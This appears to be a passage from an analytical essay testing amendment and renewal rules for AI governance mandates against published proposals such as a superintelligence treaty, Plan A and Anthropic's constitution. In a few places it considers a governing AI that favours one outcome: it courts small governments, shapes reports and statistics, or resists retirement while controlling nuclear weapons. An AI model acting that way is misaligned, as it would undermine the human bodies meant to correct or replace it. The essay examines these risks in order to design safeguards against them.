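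South Africa's National Party, which had governed since 1948, gave up far more. In the negotiations to end apartheid, it sought lasting power-sharing with a veto for minorities. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a Communist leader who negotiated for the African National Congress (ANC), proposed compulsory power-sharing for a fixed period instead. Under the interim constitution of 1993, a party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of the cabinet, and one with at least 80 could name a deputy president. Both rights would end in 1999. The National Party won 82 seats in 1994, so its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. The final constitution, adopted in 1996, did not extend power-sharing, and the party left the government within weeks, almost three years before power-sharing was due to end.

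White South Africans gave up sole rule because sanctions, debt and unrest were making it steadily harder to sustain. Uncertainty about who would lead played little part, since they were a small minority and expected to lose a free election. The settlement also protected things they valued besides office, including property and civil servants' jobs and pensions. And the ANC won slightly less than the two-thirds it needed to write the final constitution alone.

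In both cases, the privilege holders' alternative to a deal was getting worse. A state that expects to dominate AI thinks its alternative is getting better, so a privilege that fades over time would have to offer it more to win its agreement.

Temporary privileges can also outlast their deadlines. The treaty that ended the Nice weights set a second deadline of November 2014, after which only two-thirds of member states would have a European commissioner at any one time. But it let the national leaders cancel the cut unanimously. They promised to do so after Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008, and each state still has its commissioner. Unanimity was easy because every government held this privilege, whereas the Nice weights had benefited only some governments and the others had no wish to prolong them.

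Lebanon's 1926 constitution made the division of offices among religious communities provisional but set no deadline. The politicians who would have to end the arrangement owed their positions to it, and it continues a century later.

A time-limited privilege in an AI mandate therefore needs to expire automatically, and any extension should require the consent of most members that do not hold it. What the privilege allows also matters. Letting the five biotechnology powers jointly block new inspection methods for ten years would protect them during the period when they trusted the AI least. But if they controlled the AI's training for that long, they could make sure that it never recognised the deadline, which would be the quickest route to what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity.

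### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most, were not looking for such a bargain. On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted AI to stay under human direction and control, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI systems crossed certain capability levels. The twenty countries included Germany, Canada, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China or, at the launch, any other permanent member of the Security Council.

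Two days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He favoured national regulation, with international cooperation limited to sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026), but warned against forming a clique and making other countries take sides (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). China prefers governance centred on the UN, where it has a Security Council veto.

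Washington and Beijing made some narrow agreements. In late September they decided to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A declaration that followed talks in Paris on 9 November went further on common testing of advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

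These positions fit the participation condition uncomfortably well. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Forethought assumes in its calculations that both sides agree on the odds. If Washington privately puts its chance of winning at 95% and Beijing puts its own at 40%, no equal split will satisfy both. Public boasts are poor evidence of private estimates, however. Trump also said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and a government that cares mainly about coming first gains nothing from insurance against losing.

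Nobody at these meetings proposed a governing AI, and the twenty countries most open to an international institution had just insisted on human control. They might accept an AI that checked DNA orders against a list, supervised by a human court, but an AI that closed laboratories over a government's objection would be much harder to reconcile with what they signed.

### The realist objection

Realists about international politics would see all this as a reason to stop drafting neutral rules. They argue that powerful states obey rules that suit them, so a voting system that ignores who has power will lose either their membership or their obedience. For example, more than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia gave notice in 2025 that they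 were leaving. In the pathogen ban, one advanced laboratory in a country that hadn't joined could undo the work of sixty members that obeyed.

*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in the Indian Express, draws a similar lesson from cyber security, where states agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015 with the main rivals taking part. It predicts that a regime without China would become a Western club and provoke a rival Chinese bloc.

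The realist is right that founders have to give powerful states a reason to join, but that reason needn't be a permanent veto, which would stop reflecting actual power once power shifted. The UN Security Council gives Britain and France a veto each and India none. Someone matching votes to power today would hardly choose that arrangement. Strong states also have influence that no clause grants them. They can withhold money and equipment or threaten to leave, and other states will take account of that in every negotiation. This influence fades if their strength does, whereas a veto in the text would remain.

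The most powerful states also don't have to join first. The columnist wants middle powers to build something that both superpowers can join later. If such a group screened DNA orders well and restricted trade in laboratory equipment with outsiders, staying out would become less attractive, much as Merkel's threat made it less attractive for Poland. Latecomers should get the same terms as founders, or each superpower would wait for a better offer. The approach is slow, though, and it works only if the group controls something the superpowers need.

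A state that was almost certain to dominate would probably not accept a neutral rule. In Forethought's example, a country with a 99% chance of victory would want at least 91% of everything, and no neutral rule would give it that. Founders could offer such a state a privilege with an end date, but the state might refuse to give up the privilege when that date came. An AI that enforced the mandate faithfully could end the privilege on time, provided the state didn't control the computers the AI ran on.

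## Testing a draft: a model clause and the published proposals

People usually discover mistakes in an amendment clause only when they try to use it. A drafter can find many of them earlier by inventing awkward situations and working out who could do what in each.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration to test, not a recommendation.

> 1. An amendment needs the approval of at least two-thirds of the member states, together having at least two-thirds of the population of all members.
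> 2. If fewer than ten states withhold approval, the population requirement does not apply.
> 3. The states must approve the same text in two votes, three years apart.
> 4. New population figures take effect every five years.
> 5. The members can replace the governing AI by the same majority and the same two votes.
> 6. The mandate expires after 25 years unless the members renew it by the same majority and the same two votes.

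Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations join. An amendment then needs 129 states, so 65 can block it by number. By UN estimates, India has about 1.48 billion people and China about 1.41 billion, out of 8.3 billion. Together they have about 35%, and blocking an amendment on population takes just over a third. Without paragraph 2, the two together could block any amendment.

| States that oppose an amendment | Share of world population | Can they block it? |
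|---|---|---|
| India and China | 35% | No, but they could without paragraph 2 |
| The nine largest states | 55% | No |
| India, China and the eight smallest states | 35% | Yes |
| The 65 smallest states | about 1% | Yes |

The ten-state floor solves the problem of India and China but creates a worse one, because the other 184 states can overrule nine that contain most of the world's people. A sensible fix would be to remove the floor when the opposing states have more than half the world's population. The seven largest states could then block an amendment together, but any group with half the population or less would still need at least ten members.

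### Running the six tests

The clause passes the first test because exchanging the names of any two states changes nothing. It does less well when tested against past and projected populations. India and China had about 38% of the world's people in 1980, and UN projections put their combined share below a third from around the mid-2030s. The floor therefore addresses a blocking power that the two states may lose within about ten years anyway, but it would stay in the text and weaken whichever states were most populous later.

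Over thirty years, the population count would adjust as it should, without a vote. UN projections for 2054 have China falling from 17% of the world's people to about 12% and Nigeria rising from 3% to nearly 4%. The count of states doesn't change with population, so the smallest 65 could probably still block any amendment with about 1% of the world's people. The drafter could require states that block by number to have at least 10% of the population together. But then the sixty or so largest states could pass an amendment alone, and small states would lose most of the protection they get from the count of states.

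The model clause has no rule for successor states, so if a state split, each successor would get a full vote. When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, four UN seats eventually became 21, with hardly any change in population. Two large allies that each divided into five would also reach the floor of ten on their own. Making successors share the original state's vote would fix this.

No single state can demand payment for approving an amendment, but a group of small states can demand it for renewing the mandate, which expires if 65 states refuse. They could ask for aid or trade concessions in return for their votes. Requiring only a simple majority of states and of population for renewal would make this much harder. Eight tiny states, with fewer than 300,000 inhabitants between them, could also charge India and China for the eight votes those two need to reach ten. Governments that never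 answer are a problem too, because the clause counts silence as refusal.

The two votes protect less against a temporary majority than they appear to, because most national governments serve terms of four or five years and many of the same ministers would vote both times. A coalition that won both votes could raise the requirement to 95% of states, and any ten states could then block lowering it. The clause needs at least five years between the votes and a rule that any change of threshold must satisfy both the old threshold and the new one.

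The clause is weakest against an AI that favours one result. To stay in office until the mandate expires, the AI needs the support of only 65 governments, and they could be the 65 smallest. A small government with few experts of its own may also rely heavily on the AI's reports. At year 25, the AI needs 129 states to approve renewal, but if it becomes dangerous before then, the fastest lawful way to replace it takes three years. The AI could also supply the population figures, and its engineers could retrain it without a vote. The mandate would need separate provisions for emergency suspension, human statisticians and retraining.

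### The draft superintelligence treaty

Few published proposals are specific enough to test in this way. One exception is the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Human officials would enforce it, but they would face the same problem of changing the rules as technology and power shifted.

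Under Article XIV, any party can propose an amendment, and the proposal goes forward if a third of the parties support considering it. Paragraph 4 then requires every party to accept it. Under paragraph 5, a proposal recommended by the treaty's Executive Council counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

Both paragraphs require unanimity, but paragraph 5 is faster. Every government ordinarily has to accept an amendment, but if the council recommends one, paragraph 5 treats silence as acceptance. This deals with governments that never reply, which have helped to hold up the IAEA's amendment since 1999. A single rejection still blocks an amendment under either paragraph.

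The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar 90-day rule for technical changes, but under it an objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The draft treaty has no such second stage, so a state that wanted aid or a looser ban could hold out for it indefinitely. A review conference would meet every three years, but it could not override the objection either.

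Technical changes are much easier to make. *If Anyone Builds It* lets the treaty's secretariat propose new limits on training computation, the size of chip clusters and research. If the 15-member council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. In an emergency, the head of the secretariat can tighten or otherwise change these limits immediately, for up to thirty days.

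Those limits determine most of what the treaty forbids. Six governments could loosen the ban considerably, yet one state's objection would stop 190 governments from changing the number of seats on the council. Article XIV reserves "fundamental revisions" of purpose for full amendment, but neither article specifies who decides when changing a limit amounts to changing the treaty's purpose. Requiring more votes to relax a limit than to tighten it would help, because nobody can undo a training run that has already produced a dangerous system.

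The council also reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. This fails the name test indirectly, because the UN Charter names those members. Each has one vote and no veto on the new council, so the privilege is milder than the one they hold on the Security Council. But each can veto any amendment that would end this privilege.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its council would start with only the United States and China and act by consensus. Either country could veto decisions of the agreement's technical body, and inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above a certain size, anywhere in the world. Other states could join the council later, though the two founders would be in a strong position to keep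 them out.

Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no agreement could work without both countries, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if few parties have to approve a change. The second point is sound, and it is a reason not to require unanimity among all parties. But it only justifies keeping the number of approving states small, not specifying which states they are. A council whose members were chosen by their chip production at the time, for example, could be just as small without guaranteeing any state a seat in 2055. If Washington and Beijing insisted on being named, the other parties could ask for an end date for the arrangement.

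### AI 2040: Plan A

*Plan A* is a scenario running to 2040 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make AI research public, delay superintelligence until 2040 and enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could wreck the other's data centres if the deal broke down.

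Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the terms would change over time. The two governments set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate, so changing this central rule requires the consent of both. Other countries eventually join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. The plan would fail the name test as an amendment rule for the world, although its contributors could fairly reply that they were trying to get two rivals to reach any agreement.

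The main concern about countries leaving the deal in the scenario is that the agreement will collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Hidden chips also limit how long the deal can work. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of each country's chips, and a secret project using them could become decisive after somewhat more than a decade. The plan therefore aims to succeed within a decade or two. By the same reasoning, a mandate that runs for 25 years before its first renewal may outlast the conditions that made it enforceable.

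The plan tries to keep the balance of power from shifting. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, America's economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Both governments therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that all the parties monitor. This limit is reasonable for a deal that depends on two sides being able to hurt each other. A neutral amendment rule makes the limit less necessary, because votes can shift as the world changes, but the rule doesn't protect against a state strong enough to ignore the vote.

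Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they hand over what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer of government. The AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons, for example, and can refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. Humans continue to run ordinary policy because the fully aligned AIs let them, so human authority depends on the judgement about alignment being right. A retirement procedure is most useful if that judgement is wrong, but it would then have to work against AIs that control nuclear weapons.

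### A citizens' council

Governments do all the bargaining in Plan A. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving part of the decision to 100 randomly chosen Americans. They would select AI constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its models to follow. Such a constitution is the closest thing in use today to a governing AI's mandate.

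Council members would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from drafts by companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would test how models behaved under each one. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. The next council could keep, amend or replace them, and CAISI could call the council back early if AI capabilities had outgrown the current texts.

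This handles the passage of time very well. No company has a reserved place, and nothing chosen in 2027 would bind the councillors of 2057. It does less well against a temporary majority, because a single council can replace everything. Sampling luck alone would cause some reversals. If 55% of the public preferred one constitution to another, a random council of 100 would still have about a 13% chance of containing a majority for the less popular one. Requiring two successive councils to approve a replacement would cut that chance to under 2%, but would add a two-year delay.

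A company can refuse the standard by giving up its federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, since federal work is lucrative and other large customers would probably ask for the same standard. That seems plausible for now, but a company would have less reason to comply if it earned far more elsewhere. The more widely the standard spread, the more it would affect people abroad, who are excluded from the lottery.

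The briefing is the most likely route for improper influence. Experts from government and industry would write it, and some might work for companies whose drafts were under consideration. An AI that prepared the briefing could influence the result in the same way. Frazier's proposal has CAISI vet the briefing and leaves the choice to the councillors. This helps, but rival experts should be able to add their own pages.

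### Constitutions that companies write for themselves

AI companies currently decide how to amend the documents that govern their models. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andrew Hall points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution of its model Claude, and can rewrite it at any time. OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles have the same limitation, though Hall credits OpenAI with avoiding the word "constitution".

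Hall does not think the document is insincere. The document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic could retrain Claude to consider whatever the company does legitimate, so the protection lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Hall compares this to Prussia under Frederick the Great, who ruled by enlightened principles that did not bind his successors.

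An amendment rule with one author avoids holdouts but is vulnerable to capture, since anyone who gains control of the company also gains control of the text. Who controls the company therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public creates five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

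Seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the shares on sale carry the other 49.9% (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). The founders choose by majority how to cast their vote, so any four of them can decide it (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). Their share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company issues (thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The public's 49.9% can therefore never change a result on these matters, just as Luxembourg's vote could not in the early European Community.

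A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents it as a way to make directors answer to more than the stockholders. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it influences Claude's constitution through the directors it chooses.

The trust can itself be amended. Under its original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the 2026 structure.

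There is a respectable case for this structure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how it insulates Anthropic from investors, and a buyer who wanted to weaken Claude's safety rules could not do so by buying shares on the market. This is the usual argument for entrenchment, and it has the usual drawback that the same provisions protect the founders' own power. Their control ends after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. An end that depends on founders leaving is less reliable than a fixed date, and thezvi expects it to come well after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

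Hall suggests that Anthropic start with an outside board of five to seven members. The board would see safety evaluations and internal deliberations, and could delay the release of any model by 90 days, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. This would slow a bad decision without giving anyone outside the company a vote on the constitution. Hall adds that a company worried about falling behind could promise to accept outside review once its main rivals did.

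Writers disagree about whether a company can bind itself in this way. Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post, as an example of enforcement by contract. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, uses the same board to argue that a company which creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rewrote Meta's speech rules without consulting the board. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Hall also insists that the company must not be able to change the contract alone, and Meta's board apparently had no such protection on the most important questions.

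Stanger's much smaller example is a county historical society that runs an AI to answer questions about its records, with a limit on computing power and a three-year charter. If the board does not vote to renew the charter, the AI retires and the archive stays open. This default is safe because people can still read the documents themselves. It would be much harder for the society to retire the AI if its members had forgotten how to use the archive.

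### Living constitutions

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) sets out a public procedure for amending an AI constitution, with a Danish national model as the example. Citizens propose provisions, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens decides on them. Each provision the committee accepts is labelled settled if deliberation produced agreement, contested if groups still disagree about values, or underdetermined if the drafters deliberately left the answer for later.

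A contested provision includes both the winning and losing wording, and the same committee drafts both so that the minority's version is written equally well. In a mandate, this would keep the losing text ready for the next review, for example if poorer members of the pathogen ban lost a vote on who may keep virus samples for vaccines. A record of the same group always losing would also be a warning that someone had captured the process.

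But an enforcer cannot apply two versions at once. Beltoft and colleagues let those who train and deploy the AI decide how it behaves under contested provisions, with options such as following the main version or referring the case to a person. For a governing AI, leaving this choice to the trainers would give them a large part of the members' decision, so the mandate itself should specify what the AI does.

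They tested the procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee, half of it developers. Some citizens were malicious and proposed harmful provisions. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of citizens were malicious. When 60% were malicious, more than a quarter of runs failed, although the typical run still produced a constitution in which 98% of provisions were harmless. Another attack flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, which mostly delayed good proposals.

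The robustness depends on assuming that every developer is honest. In the simulation, an honest member votes for a harmful provision 15% of the time and a malicious member 95% of the time, and 25 votes are enough to adopt it. If 15 of the 25 citizen members are malicious, a harmful provision gets 19.5 votes on average and usually fails. But if all the citizens are honest and the 25 developers are malicious, it gets 27.5 and usually passes. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats, which made the process almost unaffected by malicious citizens, would make it even easier for developers to capture.

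Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that more developer seats mean less power for citizens, and that results of this kind depend heavily on their assumptions. The simulation also makes a fifth of newly settled provisions "core", after which nobody can review or contest them. Beltoft and colleagues accept that a real process might allow core provisions to be reviewed and contested. It should, because a harmful provision that became core would otherwise be permanent.

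### Results

| Text | Exchange of names | Thirty years | A state splits | A holdout | A temporary majority | An AI that favours one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model clause | Passes | Population adjusts, the count of states does not | Fails | Fails at renewal | Fails | Fails |
| Draft treaty, Articles III and XIV | Fails on five council seats | Fails | Each new party gains a veto | Fails | Text is safe, technical limits are not | Humans enforce it |
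| Scher and colleagues | Fails | Fails unless the council expands | No effect on the first two council seats | Either founder can block | Passes while the founders disagree | Humans enforce it |
| Plan A | Fails | Tries to prevent shifts in power | No effect on the two main parties | Either main party can block | Passes while the two disagree | Fails if the AIs prove misaligned |
| Frazier's council | Passes for companies, excludes foreigners | Passes | Does not arise | Companies can opt out | Fails | Depends on the briefing |
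| Claude's constitution | Fails, since one company decides | No fixed end to the company's control | Does not arise | Passes | Fails | No outside check on retraining |
| Living constitutions | Developers have reserved seats | Passes, except for core provisions | Does not arise | Passes | Fails if developers collude | Not part of the simulation |
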